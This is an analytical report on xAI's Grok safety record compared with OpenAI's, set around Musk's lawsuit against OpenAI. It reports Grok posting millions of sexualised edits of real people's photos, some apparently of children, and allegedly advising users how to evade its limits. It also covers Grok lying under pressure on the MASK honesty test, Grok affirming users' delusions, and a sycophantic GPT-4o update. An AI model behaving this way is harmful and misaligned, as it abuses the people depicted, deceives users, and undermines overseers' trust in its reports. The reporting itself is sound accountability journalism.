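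xAI explained this failure in more detail than most AI companies have explained theirs, and the mechanism makes sense, but Musk gave a different account. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, Maginative reported, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying network, which learns from vast amounts of text before anyone gives it instructions. xAI had said that the fault was in the prompt, not the model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If Musk was right, deleting three instructions would have hidden the problem without fixing it. Both accounts may be partly true, since bad instructions can bring out what a model has picked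 up in training. The replacement prompt still told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, provided it had good evidence for them.

The July failure also raises doubts about whether xAI kept the promises it had made in May. Either its reviewers approved the update, or the old instructions came in by a route that nobody was reviewing. xAI called that route "an upstream code path", which suggests the second. The company says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. Although xAI had promised constant monitoring eight weeks earlier, the update was live for 16 hours before the company switched off Grok's account.

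### Ani and Bad Rudy

In the same month, xAI added two animated companions to the Grok app. Bad Rudy, a red panda, insults users and, in the words of a journalist quoted in 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots*, suggests they "commit a variety of crimes together". The other, Ani, scores users' affection and can unlock sexual content. A news report republished by Inbox.lv found that users could open Ani even in the app's "kids mode".

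The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, complained in *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions* that the app had no meaningful age check, although Apple's store listed it as suitable for ages 12 and up. The group would probably have objected to a sexual character like Ani in any case. But a children's setting that lets children reach such a character has failed, whatever one thinks of these characters for adults.

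xAI deliberately designed and promoted Ani, and it doesn't appear to have published an explanation of the kids-mode problem or announced a fix. Six months later, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok's app, website and X account using accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised both the age checks and the moderation.

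All of this except the later tests was public when Musk testified that xAI put safety first. The public did not yet know about the delusions Adam Hourican had developed while talking to Ani that August.

### How Grok came to flood X with sexual images

xAI gave all of Grok's users tools for making and editing images in December 2025, according to the Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Grok has its own account on X. Anyone could reply to a photograph that someone else had posted, tag the account and ask for a change. Grok would edit the picture and post the result in public, where the person's friends and followers could see it. Neither the person in the photograph nor the one who had posted it had to agree.

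From late December, users made a huge number of requests for Grok to sexualise photographs of women, and some asked it to do the same to photographs of children. Software for this had existed for years, but people had to go looking for it, and the results mostly stayed on obscure sites. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online abuse, told the *New York Times* that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

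Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a joke picture of himself that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before, and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. Musk did not ask anyone to target women, and the abuse had begun before he posted, but his post advertised the feature while the abuse was under way.

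### Counting the images

The *Times* and CCDH each estimated how many of these images were sexual, using different methods.

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
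| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The newspaper ran its images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then had people check a selection. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample. Its definition was wide enough to take in anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it counted men and children too, which probably explains much of the gap between the two totals. (In its report on the later state lawsuits, The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) puts CCDH's count at eight days, but it covered eleven.)

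Neither figure is a count of victims. CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photos or the requests and could not tell who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures will have shown adults who asked for them, or people who don't exist. But both teams counted only what Grok posted publicly on X, and outsiders can't count the images people made privately on its separate app and website.

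CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that seemed to show children, which scales up to 23,338 across all the images Grok posted. Because this estimate rests on only 101 cases, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, and judging someone's age from an altered picture adds an error that nobody has measured. Many of these images may also not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. However, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies such material, confirmed that people had used Grok to make "criminal imagery of children aged between 11 and 13", according to TechSpot. So there is good evidence that Grok produced illegal images of children, but the figure of 23,000, which lawyers and journalists often repeat, is a rough estimate of all sexualised images that seemed to show children, whether or not they were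 illegal.

### Two weeks of partial fixes

At first, xAI answered journalists' questions about the images with only the words "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

On Saturday 3 January, X's safety team responded publicly for the first time. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", meaning suspension and possibly the police. Musk had already posted much the same thing. Ars Technica's report, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, pointed out that the team neither apologised for what Grok did nor promised to change it. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

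On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and xAI announced the change through Grok's account the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Subscribers give X a name and a payment card, so the change made abusers easier to trace. The *Times* found that the number of images fell sharply, but people who didn't pay could still make them in the separate app. The British government condemned the move. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that "paid subscription or non-paid subscription" made no difference to the basic problem, according to Citizen Digital's *Grok limits AI image editing to paid users after nudes backlash*. Virginia's lawyers later wrote that limiting image generation to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

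On 14 January, X placed the first real restriction on what Grok would do. DW reported that X had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" for all users, including subscribers. X also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people where they are illegal. Gizmodo called the announcement confusing because different rules applied to people who tagged Grok in a post and people who opened the Grok tab on X.

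Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok ignored most of the forbidden requests but still made some pictures that fell just outside the rule. The restrictions did not cover the app or the website. The Record reported that nearly 30 per cent of the earlier images that CCDH had identified as showing children were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them, and many stayed reachable through separate links after X had taken down the posts.

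xAI needed only a couple of weeks, under heavy pressure, to install a block that stopped most of the requests on X. That suggests it could have built one before it released the feature. No filter would have caught everything, but this one didn't need to be perfect to prevent most of what happened.

### Investigations and bans

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and by 22 January governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. The European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order, which is about to run out, stops X from deleting evidence that investigators might want later, but it is not a finding of guilt. Three Democratic US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

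California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on the 16th. According to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), he demanded that the company stop creating sexual images of people who had not consented, stop helping others create them, and stop making any sexual images of children. He gave xAI five days to confirm the steps it was taking. Bonta called the images "potentially illegal", which is a prosecutor's opinion, not a court's finding. In late November, The Record mentioned California's investigation but no lawsuit arising from it.

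Other states wrote to xAI jointly. Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) lists the signatories, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general. They asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their photos. They accepted that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume, but wanted assurances that they would last. Arizona, whose attorney general signed the letter, was also running its own investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. The attorneys general of Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico also signed, and all three had sued by the end of the year.

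### Claims by people in the pictures

People have also brought class actions over the images. In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. This works well when one feature harmed a great many people within days, but less well when the facts differ from person to person, as they do here in who is pictured, how old she was and how the picture harmed her.

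The girls who are suing X and xAI amended their complaint in July 2026 to add the case of the stepfather who killed himself and claims about xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, to which American technology companies must report child sexual abuse material they discover. xAI had reported one of the stepfather's requests, which matters to both sides. The report shows that xAI's detection worked at least once, but if its software could identify that request as a matter for the police, it is hard to see why Grok had allegedly made images of the girl for him.

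The British Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a claim in the High Court. She and the American girls have a simpler link to prove between the chatbot and the harm than the Raines do, because a person shown in a picture Grok made can use it as evidence.

### Three states go to court

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, X and the former xAI, which SpaceX has renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states are suing under consumer-protection law, as the states suing OpenAI did, and they object as much to what the company told people as to the images. X had said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and had installed safeguards. The states allege that this was misleading, and that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexual images and advises users on how to get around its limits.

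Some of Virginia's best evidence comes from xAI's published system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. xAI had started publishing its prompts to win back trust after the "white genocide" episode. The Raines' lawyers criticise a very similar instruction in ChatGPT, which told the model to "assume best intentions". Both instructions make sense for most requests but are dangerous for a few.

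The states also make an argument about motive, the same one Musk makes about OpenAI and profit. According to Virginia's lawyers, Grok was a "lagging product", so the company removed safeguards that were standard elsewhere in the industry and promoted a "spicy mode" to attract users. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," they wrote. They allege that Musk led this strategy. Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, as saying that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

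Nobody has tested these allegations in court. Rankin noted that both suits draw heavily on news reports, so they add less new information than their length might suggest. The states may learn more once they can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

The size of the penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. If each image of a Virginian counts as one, the total might be trivial for SpaceX. But in the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Jay Jones says the company misled "millions of Virginians" with accounts on X. If each of those people counts as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for every million of them.

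New Mexico sued xAI and Musk personally in a state court in Santa Fe on 1 December. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) and *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (MadRobot, 2026) describe an 83-page complaint. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of New Mexicans, both adults and children, without their knowledge. The state is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged conduct, and a permanent ban on the practices it calls deceptive and unfair.

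Owning a company does not normally make someone liable for what it does, so New Mexico will probably have to show that Musk took part himself, for instance by approving the launch or rejecting a safeguard. The part of its case that could matter most here is its claim that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to producing this material. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement does not date these warnings, although MadRobot reports that the attorney general spoke of "years of warnings". Musk testified in September 2025 that xAI put safety first. The warnings bear on that testimony only if some had reached him by then, and not if they all came in December.

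### xAI's defence

xAI's position has changed little since X's safety team first responded in January. In a statement about the Virginia and Oregon suits, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool, and said that it had tightened its protections promptly and reports such people to the police. In July 2026 it sued a user on the same theory, that the person who misuses Grok is the one responsible.

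This argument has some merit. Someone who asks for a sexual picture of a child is committing a serious crime, and few people would blame the maker of ordinary photo-editing software for what a criminal did with it. Suing users might also deter others.

But Grok, unlike ordinary software, did the work at a stranger's request and then published the result from an account that xAI ran. The misuse was not hard to foresee, since the company had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. It is also generous to say X acted "promptly", since it waited until the middle of January to block requests that were already arriving in large numbers by New Year. Even if a user is guilty, a court can hold the company responsible too.

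OpenAI defends itself in much the same way as xAI when it blames Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. On 20 January, six days after X announced its block, Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. He gave OpenAI no credit for this defense, though his own company relies on it. The defense is stronger for xAI in one way, because many of Grok's users set out to hurt someone and Adam did not. But the people Grok's images hurt were often not using Grok, so xAI cannot blame them as OpenAI blames Adam.

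## Does xAI put safety first more than OpenAI does?

xAI probably does not prioritize safety more than OpenAI does. By most measures that outsiders can check, OpenAI did more than xAI to test its models and control their release, both when Musk testified in September 2025 and in mid-2026. OpenAI's record is mediocre, though. It lost much of its safety leadership in 2024 and has since loosened some of its promises. The best evidence for Musk's side is his own views and his support for regulation, more than anything xAI has done.

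People have to infer a company's priorities from what it does when safety takes time or money. A company that put safety first would publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework would have thresholds clear enough for outsiders to tell when the company had crossed one. The company would also report its tests by the time it released a model, let outsiders run their own, give safety staff the power to stop a launch, and protect employees who complain. The most convincing evidence would be a release that it delayed or limited for safety reasons, because a delay costs a company much more than writing a policy.

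### xAI's month-old rules

xAI's framework was about a month old when Musk testified. An earlier version, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), came out in February but covered only future models "not currently in development", so it put no limits on any Grok that people could use. xAI planned to update the draft within three months but took six.

In the August version, which was more substantial, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. Grok had to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI had written with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Its rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK also had to be below 50%.

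The biology rule was sensible. xAI had identified five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies, and used separate AI filters to catch conversations about them. For cyberattacks, it relied on training Grok to refuse plainly criminal requests, because outside testers, whom it did not name, had found its models less capable than a human professional.

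The honesty rule was much weaker. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. Under xAI's limit, Grok could lie in 49 per cent of such cases and still pass. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that an advanced AI will pursue harmful aims of its own. A model could be truthful on this test and still be dangerous, or lie on it often and be too weak to do much harm.

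xAI broke even this limit within about a week. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, according to another version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI published the figure itself, which is to its credit. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

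That may well be true of a coding tool, but the framework made no exception for coding tools, and xAI decided its rule didn't matter the first time the rule was inconvenient. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* around the end of September, so it was public, or about to be, when Musk praised xAI's priorities.

xAI had also been slow to report its tests. Grok 4 went on sale on 9 July 2025, and its model card, xAI's name for a system card, did not appear until 20 August. It was xAI's first, so Grok 3 and every earlier version had come out without one.

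Much of the rest of the framework was optional. xAI wrote that it "may" publish test results and "may" shut down a system that was making a catastrophe more likely. It also counted Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, since the company was "observing and rapidly responding" to problems there. Six weeks earlier, the faulty update behind Grok's posts praising Hitler had stayed live for 16 hours.

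### OpenAI's record when Musk testified

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, more than a year before xAI's draft, and revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. OpenAI defines these levels in words. For example, one sign of High capability is that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Such definitions leave OpenAI room to decide in its own favour, and xAI's numbers were easier to check.

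By September 2025, though, OpenAI's vaguer thresholds had affected its products. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online, as High in biology and added safeguards, although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. GPT-5's system card came out with the model and included work by named outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which examine advanced AI for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

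OpenAI had also delayed a release in July 2025, when Altman postponed a model that people would be able to download and run themselves, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. A company can't recall such a model once people have copies. The delay was only a few weeks, and a company may have other reasons to miss a deadline. Still, there seems to be no public example of xAI holding back a Grok model for safety.

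There was also plenty of evidence against OpenAI. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The same month it released a GPT-4o update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI later explained that some testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its measurements and user trials looked good. Its release process had no dedicated test for sycophancy. xAI's August framework included one and cited OpenAI's account of the failure, but set no limit on how sycophantic Grok could be.

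OpenAI had also lost many of its safety staff. In 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI also disbanded a group that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, as the group's head, Miles Brundage, left.

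Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and they could lose valuable shares if they refused. Altman apologised after reporters found out, and the company released former staff from the promise. This was a serious failure because OpenAI depends on its staff to warn of problems.

Musk could therefore have found good support in 2025 for the view that OpenAI did not put safety first. Leike had been better placed than almost anyone to know. But Musk's claim compared OpenAI with xAI, and OpenAI's weakened safety operation was still doing things that xAI had barely begun.

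### When publishing became the law

On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law on advanced AI. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and extends protection for whistleblowers. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model at or before its release, according to National Law Review. Publishing that report six weeks late, as happened with Grok 4, would now break the law.

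Since the law took effect on 1 January 2026, having a framework has been much weaker evidence of a company's priorities. xAI (2025) published a new one on 31 December, the day before the deadline. By then, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies, including xAI and OpenAI.

xAI revised its rules again in June 2026. xAI (2026) now covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and commits itself to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It promises to complete its evaluations before any public release and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. These are firmer commitments than most of those in the 2025 version.

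However, xAI's explanation of how it decides what is acceptable mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" without giving a number, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment". In August 2025 an outsider could compare 71.9 per cent with the limit of 50 and see that xAI had broken its rule, but it would be much harder to tell if the company broke this one.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. xAI was not among them, but it had promised less to begin with, saying in 2025 only that it "may" shut a system down.

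When OpenAI introduced its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it restricted access at the government's request. The restriction is therefore poor evidence of what the company would have chosen by itself.

### The engineer who was about to give a safety talk

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes him as an early hire in 2024 who rose to a leadership position within months. Kim alleges he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" it would break the law, through anything from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

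Kim does not mainly blame Musk. He says that Musk expected xAI to do proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. According to Kim, Ba fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

Musk gave his deposition in the same month. If Kim is right, Musk may have sincerely believed that xAI put safety first while one of his deputies was removing a man who was trying to make it do so. That would support Musk's honesty but not his claim about the company. It would also mean that xAI broke the promise it had made only weeks earlier, in the August framework, that employees could report breaches without retaliation.

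These are one man's allegations, and he has an interest in them. He wants damages, and he filed three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt most. The week before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, had announced him as its president. But he also credited Musk with good intentions, which he had little need to do if he only wanted to cause harm.

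xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and they don't appear to have answered publicly since. Under California's whistleblower law, an employee generally has to show that his complaints contributed to his dismissal, and the employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. Emails and the slides for the presentation could settle a good deal, if the case gets that far.

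### A C and an F

The most detailed comparison of the two companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI came second with a C (2.28 out of 4.3), and xAI came seventh with an F (0.65).

| Area | What the experts looked at | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Testing for dangerous abilities, outside testers | C+ | D- |
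| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | Identifying risks, thresholds, safeguards, oversight | C+ | D |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing | C | F |
| Information sharing | Published instructions, incident reports, stance on laws | B- | D |

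One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on whether Grok could do AI research by itself. The panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and criticised xAI for not naming anyone with clear authority over safety decisions and for having no group to advise or audit it. The reviewers considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nothing tied a breach to a decision about release. xAI's new framework might have improved that part of the grade, but it arrived four weeks after the evidence cutoff.

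OpenAI did better than xAI but was still a long way from a good grade. The panel thought OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks and credited it with using a variety of outside testers. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblower policy. But OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews dangerous models. The company pays some of its outside testers, and it disclosed that their work finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. The reviewers also found its treatment of whistleblowers inconsistent with its policy, citing the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a former executive.

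In the previous edition, from December 2025, OpenAI had a C+ and xAI a D, a smaller lead for OpenAI than in the later edition. The December edition is the closer of the two in date to Musk's testimony. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced it and criticised the whole industry.

The experts can grade only what they can see, so a secretive company with excellent safety work could get a worse mark than a careless one that presents its work well. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. This matters for xAI because it did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, while OpenAI did.

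Disclosure probably explains some of the difference in the marks for testing and governance, but probably not all of it. Information sharing was one of xAI's better areas, and leaving it out barely changes OpenAI's average lead, which goes from 1.65 to 1.64 points using the usual values for letter grades. xAI also failed on current harms, where the panel could consider public incidents such as Grok's sexual images regardless of what xAI disclosed. Unlike OpenAI, xAI has published some of its system prompts, but it does not publish a detailed account of how its models should behave, as OpenAI does.

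Musk would also find it hard to call the index biased against him. He had pledged money to the institute and signed its pause letter, and one of the seven graders was Stuart Russell, his expert witness at the trial. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and not every expert graded every area, so outsiders can't tell how Russell graded xAI. If these connections affected the results at all, they probably helped xAI.

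### The best case for Musk

Musk has at least three arguments that deserve an answer. One is that he has long warned about AI, and a founder who takes the danger seriously might build a more careful company than one who doesn't.

He might, but by 2025 xAI had a record to examine. If Kim's account is accurate, Musk's concern went no further than his deputy. Axios also reported from the trial that Musk told the jury the way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it from people trying to make money on it, and then acknowledged that xAI is for-profit.

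Another argument is that a truth-seeking AI is safer. Musk has said for years that training an AI to tell comforting or politically convenient lies teaches it to deceive, and that people can't control a system that deceives them. He also thinks an AI that wants to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. xAI's mission is now to make "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

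The argument about deception is strong. Many safety researchers share that worry, and an honest chatbot would also be less likely to confirm a lonely user's delusions. The argument about curiosity is much weaker, since people study plenty of things without treating them well. Honesty also doesn't prevent every danger. Instructions for making a nerve agent can be correct and still dangerous, which is why xAI filters Grok's answers on such topics.

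An argument for truthful AI helps xAI only if Grok is unusually truthful. xAI's own rule allowed Grok to lie in almost half the cases on an honesty test, and one model lied more often than that. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Grok briefly ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump in February 2025, which xAI blamed on an employee who had come from OpenAI. In tests by Moore and colleagues, Grok went along with users' delusions far more often than OpenAI's newer model did.

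Musk's strongest argument is that he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. In August 2024 he said it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass the bill. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later.

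SB 1047 would very likely have covered xAI, so Musk was supporting a law that would have cost him money. A wish to slow OpenAI, the leader, explains this support less well than it explains his support for the pause letter, because xAI was by then spending heavily on its own models and had a smaller safety department to handle compliance. OpenAI also opposed the milder SB 53, and the index's reviewers criticised its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns on AI policy.

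Musk was ahead of OpenAI on regulation, but he was speaking for himself rather than for xAI. The same reviewers found xAI "largely silent on most policy questions" apart from his support for that one bill.

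## What was the jury allowed to hear about AI safety?

The jurors heard a lot about why AI might be dangerous but very little about harm that ChatGPT or Grok had already done. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses describe AI's risks in general terms and let lawyers ask how each company approached safety, but she excluded forecasts of human extinction and scandals involving particular chatbots. No published account of the trial shows that anyone read or played Musk's remark about suicides to the jury.

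### Prejudice against proof

Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it could lead jurors to decide out of anger, fear or another feeling unrelated to the claims, not merely if it hurts one side's case. The rule also lets a judge exclude evidence that would confuse the jury or waste its time.

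Musk had to prove that OpenAI broke the terms of his gifts, and he had to have sued in time. A teenager's suicide in 2025 is not evidence of what Musk and Altman agreed ten years earlier, but a juror who heard about it might well want to punish OpenAI. Grok's sexual images could have turned jurors against Musk in the same way.

Musk's side could argue that neglecting safety was part of the betrayal, because Altman had called safety "a first-class requirement" in his 2015 plan. But neither of the conditions Musk said he had put on his money concerned safety, so his lawyers had trouble showing why the jury needed to know what ChatGPT had told its users.

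### The order of 25 March

Before the trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude everything about xAI's business practices, Grok, and his February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. She mostly refused. At the hearing on 13 March, she remarked that he wanted billions in damages so that he could "use those billions of dollars to compete with OpenAI", according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says*. That reason was somewhat weaker by the time the trial opened, because Musk was then asking for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. But a verdict that removed OpenAI's leaders and undid its restructuring would still have helped xAI.

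In her written order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI explore xAI's corporate structure and how far the two companies compete, but she would not allow a "mini-trial about xAI". She did not rule separately on Grok, although Musk had asked her to exclude it by name. The lawyers were still arguing about Grok in the trial's first week.

The judge did not exclude the deposition testimony attached to Musk's motion. She rejected only the grounds he had given, so the lawyers could still object to particular passages for other reasons, such as hearsay. If the attached testimony included Musk's comparison of Grok with ChatGPT, her ruling did not keep the comparison from the jury.

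The judge also excluded some of Musk's best evidence, a former OpenAI executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 explaining why he had left. She did not name him, but the date and description fit Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's safety culture. She held that the posts were hearsay. Musk's lawyers said they wanted them for a different purpose, to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's transformation sooner. She answered that he had already told the court he concluded in 2023, a year before the posts, that OpenAI had changed. To put the criticism before the jury, his lawyers would have needed its writer as a witness.

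None of these rulings was final. If one side "opens the door" by raising a restricted subject, the other may ask the judge to let it respond, and the lawyers argue the point without the jury present. Gonzalez Rogers also said lawyers could use excluded evidence to attack a witness's credibility if they discussed it with her first.

### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Musk's lawyers hired Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, to explain the dangers of AI. He proposed to give the jury four opinions:

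- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and "systemic effects".
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.
- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody addresses them adequately.

OpenAI tried to exclude him altogether, arguing that his opinions were irrelevant because he had not examined its safety practices. The judge disagreed because she thought he could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, even if he had nothing to say about its testing. She also saw no unfair prejudice, since Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. Presumably she meant that a warning about profit and AI would count against both sides.

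OpenAI's lawyers said Russell's opinion about incentives rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge allowed the opinion, pointing to his decades in the field and the evidence he cited of huge private investment.

The opinion about catastrophe was more contentious. Local News Matters reported that at the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk that AGI would threaten humanity's existence at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. That compounds to about 10 to 26 per cent for the decade. The lawyer argued that the figures had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about their own families. Musk's side replied that Russell had not quantified the risk himself and had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed.

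That reply probably led the judge to exclude the opinion. An expert may rely on other people's work, but he can't just repeat what they said outside court. If Russell did not adopt the numbers as his own, OpenAI's lawyers could not usefully question him about how anyone had arrived at them. The judge gave that reason for excluding the opinion, and added that its prejudicial effect substantially outweighed its value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

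She was right about the numbers, because nobody can check an annual probability of extinction against past extinctions, and a juror might mistake a famous professor's figure for a measurement. Her wording was less clear about whether Russell could call the risks catastrophic without giving figures.

### Musk's case against profit

Musk was the first witness, and his lawyer Steven Molo had him start with the danger of AI. Musk said that Larry Page had once called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about an AI that might be sentient. He recalled his brother telling him that his constant talk of AI safety was "a buzzkill". Axios reported that he said the people who build AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

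He also told the jury AI was a "double-edged sword". He said it might cure every disease and make everyone wealthy, but could also "kill everyone", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Asked what AGI was, he said AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year.

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that Musk "managed to skirt" the judge's guidance on such matters. There was a respectable legal reason to let him talk, however, because a donor's fears, even mistaken ones, help explain why he gave money to a charity and what he wanted from it. Oddly, jurors therefore heard about extinction from the plaintiff, an interested party, and not from the scientist who had studied AI for nearly fifty years.

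### Savitt's cross-examination

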